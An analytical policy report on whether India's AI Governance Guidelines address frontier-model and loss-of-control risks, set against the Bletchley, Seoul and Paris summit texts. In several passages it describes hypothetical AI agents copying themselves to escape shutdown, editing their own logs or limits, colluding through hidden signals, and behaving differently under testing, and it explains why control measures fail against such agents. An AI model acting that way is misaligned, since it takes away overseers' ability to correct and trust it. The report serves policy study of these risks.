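# Frontier AI and catastrophic risk in India's AI Governance Guidelines

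## Who wrote the guidelines, and what the January 2025 draft said about powerful AI

The India AI Governance Guidelines are the country's main policy document on artificial intelligence, and they are non-binding. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published them on 5 November 2025. They grew out of a draft that a government subcommittee released for comment in January 2025. Both texts cover in detail harms that people already suffer, such as deepfakes and discrimination. This report examines how far they also address the dangers of the most capable AI models.

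A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, for instance if a software agent copies itself to another machine when its operators try to shut it down. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, for instance if a terrorist group used a model's instructions to make a biological weapon. *India's AI Gambit*, a report from the Indian think tank NatStrat, raises both as national security concerns.

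Present harms are those that AI already causes, such as deepfake pornography. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* cites a study in which 15% of UK adults had seen such images. The line between present harms and catastrophic risks is not always clear. When criminals use AI to break into a bank account, the harm is a present one, but the same methods could cause a catastrophe if used against a national power grid.

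### The committees and the timetable

In 2023 the government set up a high-level advisory group on AI under its Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood. The subcommittee that wrote the draft began work under this group on 9 November 2023. Balaraman Ravindran headed the subcommittee. According to USISPF's *Briefer on MeitY's Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), he leads the data science and AI department and the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras.

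In the fourteen months before the draft appeared, officials disagreed about how much regulation AI needed. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that MeitY, which would publish the draft, favoured a "light touch approach". A member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council had called for "proactive regulatory intervention", and another official involved in AI policy thought MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks. The subcommittee was therefore writing for a government that had not settled on an approach.

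MeitY released the draft on 6 January 2025. Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report* gave the original deadline for public comments as 27 January, but the consultation closed on 27 February, according to IndiaAI, the website of the government's AI programme. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) reports more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals. In July 2025 the ministry formed a drafting committee to review the submissions and write the final text.

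Ravindran chaired this committee too. Debjani Ghosh, a fellow at the government think tank NITI Aayog, and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the technology think tank iSPIRT, also served on both bodies. The other eight people on the drafting committee's list were mostly officials of MeitY, its IndiaAI programme and the telecommunications department, but they included Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, and Amlan Mohanty, another NITI Aayog fellow. Nobody on the list was affiliated with the home, defence or external affairs ministries, although the final text lists national security as one of AI's risks.

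Several members had already worked on the tools that the Guidelines would recommend. The Guidelines cite an incident-reporting framework that Ravindran co-wrote, a study of self-regulation by Mohanty, and an iSPIRT paper on building legal rules into technology. This earlier work may help explain why the same tools appear in both the January draft and the final November text.

The two groups also shared their terms of reference, which MeitY prints in an annexure. The government asked them for:

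- a framework that promotes innovation and adoption while reducing risks to individuals and society
- a rationale for India's approach that rests on local factors
- a foundation of trust for the long-term growth of the digital ecosystem
- practical guidelines for industry, with ease of doing business in mind
- principles for regulators in each sector.

The phrase "risks to individuals and society" is broad enough to include catastrophic risk. But no item mentions advanced models, national security or large-scale harm, so the members could fulfil their mandate without considering any of these.

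Neither the draft nor the final Guidelines are law. Matthan (2025) stressed in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* that the November Guidelines are the committee's recommendations, and that the government must still decide which to carry out. Accounts differ on how much the committee changed the draft. The law firm AZB & Partners wrote in *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) that the Guidelines build on the draft's conceptual foundation, while a news report that LexisNexis republished as *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) called them a significantly changed revision.

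### The draft's principles and its remark on human control

The account of the draft below draws on submissions that quote it or answer it heading by heading, and on press and legal summaries. Two especially detailed submissions came from the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, and the Cell for Law and Technology at NLIU Bhopal, a national law university (*Submission of Comments from Public on the Report on AI Governance Guidelines*, 2025).

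The subcommittee began with a list of principles, drawing on those that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. The list includes transparency, accountability, privacy and security, fairness and non-discrimination, and human-centred values. "Digital by design governance" is a more distinctively Indian addition, in keeping with the country's large public digital systems for identity and payments.

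The principle that matters most for powerful AI is "safety, reliability and robustness". Under it, AI systems should be monitored regularly to make sure that they work to their specifications and perform their intended functions. The Cell for Law and Technology asked who would do the monitoring and what would happen if they found a problem. Both questions are harder to answer for frontier models. A bank can write down what a credit-scoring tool should do and check the tool against it, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses that its developer never listed, and the dangerous ones may be among them.

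One remark in the draft concerns autonomy directly. While explaining why it did not define AI, the subcommittee observed that AI can now perform complex tasks "without active human control or supervision". The Centre for Internet & Society pointed to this phrase and urged the subcommittee to emphasise the need for "humans in the loop", meaning people who review or approve what a system does.

The remark is not a warning about loss of control. A trading program may place thousands of orders without supervision while its owner can still switch it off. Control is lost when the owner can no longer switch the system off, or when the system's behaviour hides the need to do so. A policy to address this risk would need to cover how developers test whether a model accepts correction, and what they must do if it does not. The Centre's submission mentions no such proposal accompanying the remark.

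The subcommittee also wanted to use technology to enforce rules, which it called a "techno-legal" approach. One application was tracing unlawful information through AI developers and deployers after a valid government request, to investigate crimes and "security incidents", among other purposes. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report* found the term "techno-legal" unclear, since it could mean obligations on how companies design AI systems or merely better tools for regulators. The difference matters for frontier models because only obligations on design would apply to a model before its release.

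### Gaps in existing law

In the draft's gap analysis, the subcommittee considered whether India's existing laws could handle the problems that AI creates. It concluded that, in general, most of the necessary laws exist and the main task is to ensure that they are followed and enforced.

The subcommittee applied this reasoning to deepfakes, listing criminal and civil laws that the authorities could already use to detect and remove malicious synthetic media and prosecute those responsible. The Cell for Law and Technology accepted the list but objected that it left out the surge of deepfakes around India's elections. It also wanted the subcommittee to say whether the country needed a specific deepfake law.

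The subcommittee wrote that Indian copyright law allows only "a very closed list of activities" using copyrighted data without permission, and exempts neither commercial research nor research by non-profit institutions. On this reading, companies that train models on copyrighted work in India would be exposed to infringement claims. The Centre for Internet & Society called that presumption premature because training makes "non-expressive" use of a work, meaning that the model learns patterns from the text and the developer does not republish it. Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines* describes bias as another of the gaps. The subcommittee was also concerned that the growth of AI could lead to market dominance and unfair trade practices.

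The draft's passage on cybersecurity comes closest to the concerns of frontier safety researchers. The subcommittee noted that AI enables people without technical expertise to do sophisticated things, and that this may heighten the risk. Researchers who study biological and chemical misuse make much the same argument. They fear that a capable model would let many more people do the great damage that experts already can. The draft used the argument to support upgrading compliance to keep pace with AI. The Cell for Law and Technology criticised this proposal as vague because the subcommittee suggested no legislation.

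### The incident database

The subcommittee proposed a permanent committee to coordinate AI policy across ministries and a Technical Secretariat inside MeitY to advise it. The Secretariat's tasks would include running a national database of AI incidents. NITI Aayog had recommended something similar in 2021.

According to a Hindustan Times article reposted by SFIT Library (2025), the broad definition of an incident could include cyber incidents, malfunctions, discriminatory results, privacy violations and physical safety problems. It also covered "unexpected emergent behaviour", meaning abilities or conduct that a system's developers did not foresee. The Secretariat could therefore have used the database to record early signs of loss of control, such as an AI agent evading its instructions.

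The subcommittee, however, wanted the incident database to provide evidence of "actual risks" from problems people had already experienced, so that the authorities could avoid repeating them. The Centre for Internet & Society objected that an incident is already a harm rather than a risk, and that the proposal replaced assessment before deployment with recording after the fact. This is a serious weakness for catastrophic risks. Reports of biased hiring software can help a ministry understand the next case, but there are no reports to learn from for an attack that has never happened, and the harm from even one would be unacceptable.

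Reports of near misses could fill part of the gap if they came from the right people. But the subcommittee emphasised reports from public-sector organisations that deploy AI, and the Centre doubted that these organisations would know enough about how their tools work. Warning signs in a frontier model are likely to appear first inside the company that builds it, and nearly all such companies are outside India.

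Work on incident reporting continued while MeitY considered the comments. *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* (Grover, 2025) described a draft standard from the telecommunications department's technical arm that would cover network outages, power-grid failures and security breaches. The standard would thus include critical infrastructure, but only incidents that had already occurred.

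### Baseline commitments for "high capability" systems

The draft's most direct reference to powerful AI is in its fourth recommendation, which calls for the Technical Secretariat to work with industry on voluntary commitments to transparency across the AI ecosystem, and on "baseline commitments for high capability/widely deployed systems". Companies face no legal penalty for breaking voluntary commitments.

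The Centre for Internet & Society describes the contents as a list of transparency measures and "peer review by third parties". The subcommittee also applied the transparency requirement to government, giving law enforcement as its example. The Centre welcomed this and asked for audits too, arguing that disclosure alone does not make anyone responsible.

It is hard to say who would have fallen under the baseline, because the Centre's submission doesn't define "high capability" or set a threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training or a score on a test. The slash in the phrase adds to the difficulty by joining two different properties. A simple chatbot with a hundred million users is widely deployed but may pose no catastrophic risk, while a model that can find new flaws in banking software is dangerous even if only twenty people have access to it. Wide use calls for checks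 on accuracy and fairness, while high capability calls for checks on what the model could do if misused or acting on its own initiative.

Testing for dangerous capabilities serves this last purpose. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) explains that testers look for abilities developers hope not to find, such as helping someone create a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Outside reviewers could have done this testing as part of peer review, but only if the commitments had told them to look for such abilities.

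Enforcement would have been light, because the subcommittee advised against giving the coordinating committee or its Secretariat a statutory basis at that stage, saying the decision needed more analysis. The Secretariat could have tried to persuade companies but would have had no statutory power to inspect them. Some of its experts would also have come from industry. The Centre for Internet & Society warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, and proposed capping the share of industry representatives.

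The subcommittee addressed binding rules separately. It recommended a sub-group to suggest measures for the Digital India Act, a proposed replacement for the Information Technology Act of 2000. The month the draft was released, MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said the ministry was in no hurry with that bill.

Mohanty and CeRAI, Ravindran's centre at IIT Madras, published a study of self-regulation in April 2025. The study found no consensus among policymakers and companies on whom voluntary commitments should cover, though those consulted leaned towards starting with a few large "anchor firms". Most agreed that self-regulation should deal with harmful AI-generated outputs, again a concern about present harms.

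The Centre for Internet & Society doesn't discuss any passage of the draft on loss of control, biological or chemical weapons, or dangerous-capability testing, and neither does *Submissions on the AI Governance Guidelines Development Report*, from the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body. This suggests that the draft had no such passages but doesn't prove it, because commenters may not mention everything a draft contains. The evidence about a safety institute is firmer. DSCI wrote that "the proposed AI Safety Institute" might be better placed than the Technical Secretariat to manage risks specific to AI, so plans for an institute were circulating during the consultation, even though the subcommittee had assigned the incident database and the talks with industry to a secretariat inside MeitY.

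## What the final guidelines say about loss of control and national security

The final Guidelines go further than the subcommittee did. They list loss of control as a risk, briefly discuss how to reduce it, and give national security its own category. These passages fill a few of the document's roughly sixty pages. Most of the rest covers adoption, skills and the use of existing law.

### The list of risks

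In their chapter on risk mitigation, MeitY's India AI Governance Guidelines sort AI risks into six categories: malicious uses, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control, and national security. The entry on loss of control is a single line about disruption to "public order and safety". The longer entry on national security lists disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons as examples.

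The list closely follows the work of committee member Mohanty, who proposed classifying AI systems by the same six risks, in the same order, in the April 2025 paper on self-regulation. The committee's endnote cites a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper by Mohanty and Shatakratu Sahu, which contains an earlier version of the list with five categories, the last being loss of control.

The committee softened the list it borrowed from the Carnegie paper. In that paper, systemic risks arise when sectors such as finance and healthcare depend on a few AI systems, with "potentially catastrophic effects". The Guidelines instead describe them as disruptions to the AI supply chain from market concentration, geopolitical instability and regulatory changes. The committee also did not include the misuse of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or superintelligence (AI that surpasses human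 intelligence and may pursue goals at odds with humanity's), both of which appear in the paper's longer table of thirteen risks.

Mohanty had treated these two dangers differently. The April paper argued that weapons threats would probably need binding rules because they pose a greater risk than other categories, but that superintelligence might need no regulation yet because its risks were unclear and there was no tangible evidence of harm. Although Mohanty was a member of the committee, its published text omits weapons misuse without giving a reason.

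Loss of control is also missing from the ten-point overview near the front of the Guidelines, although the overview's summary of risks includes threats to national security. An official who read only the overview would not learn that the committee considered loss of control a risk.

### Fast progress and covert coordination

The committee began the Guidelines by noting that some experts expect AI to outperform humans in communication, scientific research and creative work within a decade. It cited *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues released in January 2024. They questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

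The committee left that finding out. The finding is weak evidence of the true probability, because researchers have no past cases to check their estimates against, and most respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But the committee did report the same researchers' forecasts of fast progress, which are also guesses.

A later passage on foresight comes closer to the concerns of frontier safety researchers. The committee warned that advanced AI systems might create "covert protocols" or work together in ways that cause "disruptive loss of control". It called for monitoring standards, audit trails and human review at critical decision points.

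A company's AI purchasing agent and a supplier's AI sales agent could come to signal a secret price agreement through their choice of ordinary phrases. A human reviewer would approve every message. An audit trail would preserve the conversation, but uncovering the agreement would require research into detecting hidden signals. The safety institute's list of functions includes studying "emerging risks" in general but doesn't mention this problem.

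The committee also wanted foresight studies and simulation exercises, though only as India's AI ecosystem matures. Its action plan puts scenario planning and new laws for emerging risks and capabilities in the long-term column, but none of the columns have dates.

### Circuit breakers, human review and their limits

In the three-paragraph passage "Mitigating Loss of Control", the committee starts from the premise that AI systems can evolve unpredictably. It says that, where appropriate, people should be able to review or override a system's outputs at critical decision points before harm occurs. Where a system works too fast for that, its operators should consider circuit breakers, automated checks or built-in constraints. Critical sectors should also have regular monitoring and testing, audit trails and reporting protocols.

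The committee gives high-speed algorithmic trading as its example of a system too fast for human review. A faulty program might send 1,000 sell orders a second, each for 100 shares. If its supervisor needs 30 seconds to stop it, the program will have tried to sell three million shares. Requiring a person to approve each order would prevent this but make the program useless. A constraint capping total sales at 50,000 shares would stop it after half a second. A circuit breaker could also halt all trading in the share once its price fell by a set percentage, and the audit trail would later show which orders caused the fall.

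These safeguards work because every order must pass through a gateway that the program does not control. The harm also shows up immediately in numbers, such as price and volume, so an automated check can detect it without having to determine the program's purpose.

A general-purpose agent, such as one that maintains a company's software and has access to its code, email and cloud accounts, is harder to contain. Requiring human approval before the agent deletes data, spends money or changes access rights would prevent many accidents. A spending cap would work much like the trading limit, and a switch that cancels the agent's passwords would act as a circuit breaker. Any company that uses such agents should have these protections.

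They would be much less effective against an agent that was evading its operators' control. No single number measures whether its conduct is dangerous, and a harmful plan might consist of a hundred routine steps that each look reasonable to a reviewer. The agent might be able to edit the logs or the limits, because its job is to maintain such systems. If it had already copied itself to an outside server, cancelling its passwords would not stop the copy.

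Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) made much the same point in the committee's source for the passage, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger, and that models may behave differently in tests than in use, which weakens the case for relying on regular testing. The committee cited the report in an endnote to support the passage's first sentence, on the risk of losing control, but did not take up these warnings about containment.

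The committee also used the term "loss of control" more broadly than RAND did. In the RAND report it cited, Somani and colleagues defined loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences. The committee's only worked case, algorithmic trading, falls outside this definition because a trading program is not general-purpose, and the Guidelines' glossary describes algorithmic trading as rule-based.

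*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, it calls for investment in advance to restrict what an AI system could attack. Nearly all of the committee's safeguards rely on someone still being able to intervene.

### National security and the safety institute

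The committee's most specific security proposal concerns the incident database inherited from the draft. It wanted the database to include classified intelligence on AI-enabled disinformation, cyberattacks and hybrid threats. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, would help monitor weaknesses in AI systems across critical sectors. Law enforcement agencies could work with the safety institute to use incident reports to develop risk frameworks for telecom networks, energy grids and nuclear plants.

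The database would also draw on more sources than the subcommittee had emphasised. The committee encouraged private companies and individuals, as well as public bodies, to report in confidence and without the threat of penalties. This makes a frontier developer more likely to report a warning sign. However, companies may hold back if they know that police and intelligence agencies use the same system, and the committee said only that classified information must be stored and sent securely.

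It is also unclear whether near misses would count as incidents. The committee used the OECD's definition in the main text, which requires an incident to lead to a specific harm. The glossary's definition is wider and includes a system that "behaves unpredictably, potentially causing harm". If an agent tried and failed to switch off its own monitoring, the company could report it under the glossary's definition but not the OECD's.

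Existing law gives some protection against cyberattacks on infrastructure. CERT-In's 2022 directions require organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days. Rules from 2014 require safeguards and monitoring in sectors that the government designates as critical. These duties are binding whether or not an attacker used AI. But they fall on the operators of infrastructure such as the power grid, and don't require AI developers to check whether their models can plan such an attack.

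The guidelines list autonomous weapons among the risks but don't mention them in the recommendations. The committee suggested seats on the AI Governance Group for the home and external affairs ministries but not for the defence ministry. The group's expert advisers would include people with national security experience. NatStrat has since urged the government to develop operational frameworks for the provisions on "out of control" AI and on national security, which suggests it found them too general to apply as written.

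Much of the technical work would go to the IndiaAI Safety Institute. The committee wanted it to test AI systems, assess risks, draft standards, train officials and represent India in the international network of such institutes. The tools it would promote are for reducing bias, testing fairness and explaining how systems reach their results. Its forecasts would cover AI's potential impact and issues in online safety, privacy, data governance, labour and competition. The institute could interpret "emerging risks" to include cyberattack or weapons capabilities, but it would have no power to demand access to a model.

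The table compares measures aimed at frontier models with the closest provision in the Guidelines.

| Measure | Closest provision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Safeguards in proportion to risk, with health and finance as examples of sensitive sectors | A test score, amount of training compute or other line that identifies frontier models |
| Testing before release | Testing by the safety institute; voluntary publication of red-teaming results, from deliberate attempts to make a system fail | A duty on developers to test dangerous capabilities or give the institute early access |
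| Compute reporting | Subsidised access to more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI | A duty to report large training runs |
| Weapons misuse | Autonomous weapons in the list of risks | Any provision on biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Emergency response | Incident database and existing cyber reporting | A threshold for declaring a loss-of-control emergency and a plan for handling one |

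Some of these ideas were in the committee's own sources. Somani and colleagues recommended that governments track computing resources and consider mandatory reporting of AI risks and incidents. They also pointed out the lack of clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. The draft's vague phrase about baseline commitments for "high capability" systems does not appear in the final text.

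For India, the lack of testing requirements for models offered to Indian users is a more serious gap than the lack of a duty to report training runs in the country. Nearly all the companies that build frontier models are abroad, so a reporting duty would cover few of these models, while testing requirements would cover many more.

### The committee's reasons

The committee had serious arguments for regulating AI's applications through existing sectoral regulators rather than regulating the underlying technology. The same model may summarise court filings for a law firm and recommend drug doses in a hospital. Rules on the model would burden both uses, while a health regulator, which already understands hospitals, can set conditions for the dangerous one. One expert whom the Carnegie Endowment interviewed compared regulating AI to "regulating operating systems". A start-up founder added that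 India's competitive advantage lies in applications.

This reasoning works when a regulated organisation stands between the model and the harm. If a terrorist group uses a model to design a pathogen, no regulator supervises that use. The developer may be the only company that could have prevented the harm, and only before or during release.

The committee's second argument was that existing law covers many of the risks. At the launch, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said the focus remained on "using existing legislation wherever possible". Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, summed up the framework as "Do No Harm", according to the government release that published the official text, the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025).

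An annexure to the Guidelines lists seven kinds of harm, including deepfake impersonation, discriminatory hiring and market manipulation by trading algorithms, along with existing laws that apply to them. The committee also looked for gaps in the law, and wanted a review of the law against prenatal sex selection because someone could use AI to determine a foetus's sex from a medical scan. But none of the seven harms involves loss of control or an attack on infrastructure. The listed laws also work largely by punishing offenders or compensating victims, which is of little use after a catastrophe.

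On this basis the committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks", which leaves room for a different conclusion if the assessment changes. The committee wanted that assessment to rest on evidence of harm in India, and there is a good case for this. The Carnegie paper had found no credible classification of AI risks for the country, and it reported that many experts saw no evidence of market failure that would justify the cost of new rules. Without evidence of harm, regulators with limited staff could easily write rules for the wrong problem.

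The same paper quotes a legal expert who objected to waiting for harm, saying that regulation should be "risk-based, not harm-based because the harm has already occurred". Regulators could address this objection by using test results. If testers found that a model could help a novice make a nerve agent, a regulator would have evidence of danger before any attack. The committee asked for evidence of harm but did not say whether such results would qualify.

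The committee recommended voluntary measures for the time being because they can be changed quickly and let regulators see which practices work before writing them into law. Some could become mandatory as the industry matures. This sequence is sensible for many risks, but the committee set no date or event that would trigger the move to mandatory rules.

The incentives to comply may also be weak for the largest developers. The committee's examples were access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials with some legal protection), public recognition, technical help and venture capital. A foreign company that already sells a frontier model worldwide needs these less than an Indian start-up does. Mohanty had suggested tying public contracts and IndiaAI grants to voluntary commitments, and called financial incentives arguably the most important kind.

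### "Innovation over Restraint" and "real and present harm"

The Guidelines are based on seven principles, or sutras, which the committee adapted from an August 2025 report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. The third, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution, "all other things being equal".

Read literally, this means that if two policies are equally safe, the government should choose the one that allows more innovation. It is not an instruction to regulators to accept a serious danger for the sake of growth. But it is hard to decide when other things are equal, because nobody can give a reliable probability for loss of control. An agency that treats an unmeasured risk as no risk will always decide in favour of release.

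The committee also noted the central bank report's call for a "tolerant" attitude to first-time or one-off failures by financial firms. A bank can correct an unfair loan decision and compensate the customer, so some tolerance helps it learn. But regulators most need to prevent the first occurrence of a catastrophic failure. The committee did stress that enforcement should focus on preventing harm, and it left each regulator to choose its own approach.

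The guidelines advise regulators to give priority to risks that involve "real and present harm" or that endanger people's lives, livelihoods or well-being. A model that could help to cause a pandemic endangers lives even if nobody has misused it yet, so a regulator could cite this advice to support action on catastrophic risk. However, the executive summary shortens the advice to "mitigating real harms", and the committee told regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they were necessary.

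### How far the safeguards bind anyone

The strongest wording on loss of control is in the committee's recommendations, which asked the government to "require human oversight" and other safeguards, especially in sectors with critical infrastructure. MeitY's summary of 15 February 2026 changed "require" to "mandating". The summary still lists the item as a committee recommendation and names no law or regulator that would impose it, so the new wording doesn't appear to create a legal duty.

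Other wording became weaker. In November the committee wrote that humans should have "final control" over AI systems as far as possible. The February summary changed this to "meaningful control" wherever possible. Final control implies that a person can overrule the system, while an official could interpret "meaningful control" as something less.

The government made a stronger claim in December 2025, when Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and IT, told the upper house of Parliament that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" (Press Information Bureau, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*, 2025). The statement gave bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as examples of risk, but did not mention loss of control or national security.

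Taken literally, the claim is wrong. The Guidelines are non-binding, so they cannot forbid a company to deploy anything. They also do not define a high-risk system, so a company could not use them to determine whether it had one. According to Prasada's own statement, they create no new statutory mechanisms, such as independent audits or oversight bodies, and rely on existing laws.

The claim is easier to defend if it refers to those laws. A bank that uses AI to approve loans has to follow the central bank's rules, whatever the Guidelines contain. But a developer could offer a frontier model to the Indian public without testing it for dangerous capabilities, and nothing in the Guidelines would give a regulator the power to stop the release.

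## How the guidelines compare with the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits

India had already agreed to two international texts on frontier models when MeitY formed the drafting committee in July 2025. Both came from a series of government AI summits that began in the UK in 2023. Governments set out an agenda on the risks of the most capable models at Bletchley Park and Seoul, then gave more attention to access, development and sustainability in Paris and New Delhi.

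### Bletchley, November 2023

The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists India as a participant, along with the European Union and 27 other countries, including China and the United States. The participants defined frontier AI and agreed that it carries "particular safety risks".

The Bletchley Declaration warns that people could deliberately misuse a model, or that a model could act in ways its developers did not intend, which it calls "unintended issues of control". It sees potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and is especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It says companies that build unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing.

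The same governments also called for action on bias, privacy and fairness, and welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. They accepted that each country might classify risks according to its "national circumstances". The drafting committee's plan for an India-specific risk framework is consistent with that wording.

A smaller group of governments addressed testing in a separate statement, which appears in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The statement lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, but not India's, alongside companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

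### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit produced a declaration by national leaders, a statement by ministers and a set of company commitments. India joined only the ministers' statement.

The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the text agreed by the leaders, is fairly general. The leaders put innovation and inclusivity beside safety as goals, supported the creation of AI safety institutes and took note of the companies' commitments. They represented the ten countries and the EU that were also listed in the Bletchley testing statement. Both lists record who attended the leaders' sessions, so India's absence from them doesn't show that it rejected either text.

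Ministers from 27 countries, including India, and an EU representative met the next day. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is much more specific. The ministers recognised their role in establishing "frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models that are commercially or publicly available in their countries. This wording covers a model that an American company sells to users in India.

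The ministers also gave examples of severe risk. A model might give terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, this was the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

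The ministers accepted, in some detail, that governments should deal with frontier models as a separate subject. But their statement was not a treaty. In it they mostly "recognized" and "acknowledged" points, and they set no date for the national frameworks.

### How a risk threshold works

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, shows how a threshold could work in practice. None of the sixteen companies that originally made the commitments was Indian, although the group included firms from South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates as well as the large American developers.

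Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, stating what level of risk it considered intolerable, how it would measure a model against that level, and what it would do if the model exceeded it. Companies would assess models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. If safeguards could not bring the risk back below that level, the company would not deploy the model and, in extreme cases, would not develop it.

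Suppose a company worries that a model could help untrained people make a nerve agent. It designs a harmless task that requires similar skills, which 5% of volunteers can complete without AI. The company decides in advance that it will not release a model that raises this figure above 10%. A new model, tested without safeguards, raises it to 25%. The company trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter and pays outside experts to try to defeat both. It can release the model if the figure falls to 6%, but if the figure stays at 20%, it has to keep working on the safeguards or abandon the release.

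The method has two weaknesses. Companies choose their own thresholds and can change them if they explain the change publicly. The tests may also miss what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the second edition of a scientific review that governments requested at Bletchley, found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A model could therefore stay below a threshold during testing and cross it after release.

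Even so, testing of this kind has changed how companies behave. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year.

### Paris, February 2025

India co-hosted the Paris summit with France and signed its closing statement, as did China. The statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and its signatories agreed on the need to reduce inequalities and assist developing countries. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that discussion of AI's risks was "sidelined", while its energy demands were on the programme.

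The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris summit statement. The United States objected that "excessive regulation" could stifle AI, according to South Asia Times' *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* (2025). Its objection was not that frontier risks received too little attention.

The ministers had also aimed to have proposals on thresholds ready by the Paris summit. A year after the summit, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* that global frameworks for managing risk were "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks. Governments had evidently not yet agreed on common numerical thresholds.

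### What the committee left out

The drafting committee had a mandate to study global developments, and an annexure to the Guidelines summarises the approaches of 13 jurisdictions, including Australia and South Africa. Yet the Guidelines do not cite the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris summits, and they never use the word "frontier" to describe an AI model.

The committee did refer to international work, including the network of AI safety institutes. As an example of voluntary commitments, it listed the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 adopted in its Hiroshima process. The leaders at the Seoul summit had supported the same code. An Indian company that wanted to follow international practice on powerful models could start with this code, but the committee did not recommend any particular provision.

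The table compares the Guidelines with the two frontier-risk texts that India joined.

| Point | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul ministerial statement | The Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Defined | A separate subject for national frameworks | Not named |
| Severe misuse | Cybersecurity and biotechnology | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks and autonomous weapons |
| Loss of control | "Issues of control" | Deception, evasion of safeguards and self-copying | A listed risk, with general safeguards |
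| Thresholds | None | Governments to help identify them | None |
| Testing | Expected of frontier developers | Outside evaluation and shared guidelines | By the safety institute, with no duty to test before release |
| Company duties | "Particularly strong responsibility" for frontier developers | Developers' "particular responsibility" | Voluntary measures and liability in proportion to function and risk |
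| Cooperation | Research network on frontier safety | Safety institutes to share methods and data | Safety institute network, G20, UN and OECD |

The Guidelines come closest to Bletchley on loss of control and cyberattacks. They differ much more from Seoul, where India had accepted that governments should help identify thresholds, that models might assist with chemical or biological weapons, and that frontier models needed a risk framework. The committee included none of these in the Guidelines. It came closest to discussing chemical or biological weapons when it compared AI with nuclear energy and biotechnology, as technologies with both good and harmful uses.

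The Guidelines have more in common with the Paris summit. The committee devoted its first set of recommendations to wider access to data and computing power. One of its seven principles includes environmental sustainability, and under it the committee encouraged smaller, "lightweight" models that use fewer resources. This is sensible for a country where computing power is scarce, but it does not reduce the danger from the large foreign models that Indians use.

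### Ravindran's place on the international panel

Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the committee, was familiar with the research on frontier risk. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members* names him as India's representative on the panel, and Bengio and colleagues list him as an author of the report's 2026 edition. Panel members gave technical feedback and did not endorse policies, so his role doesn't commit him to any view on regulation. But given his involvement, the committee is unlikely to have left out thresholds because no one on it knew about them.

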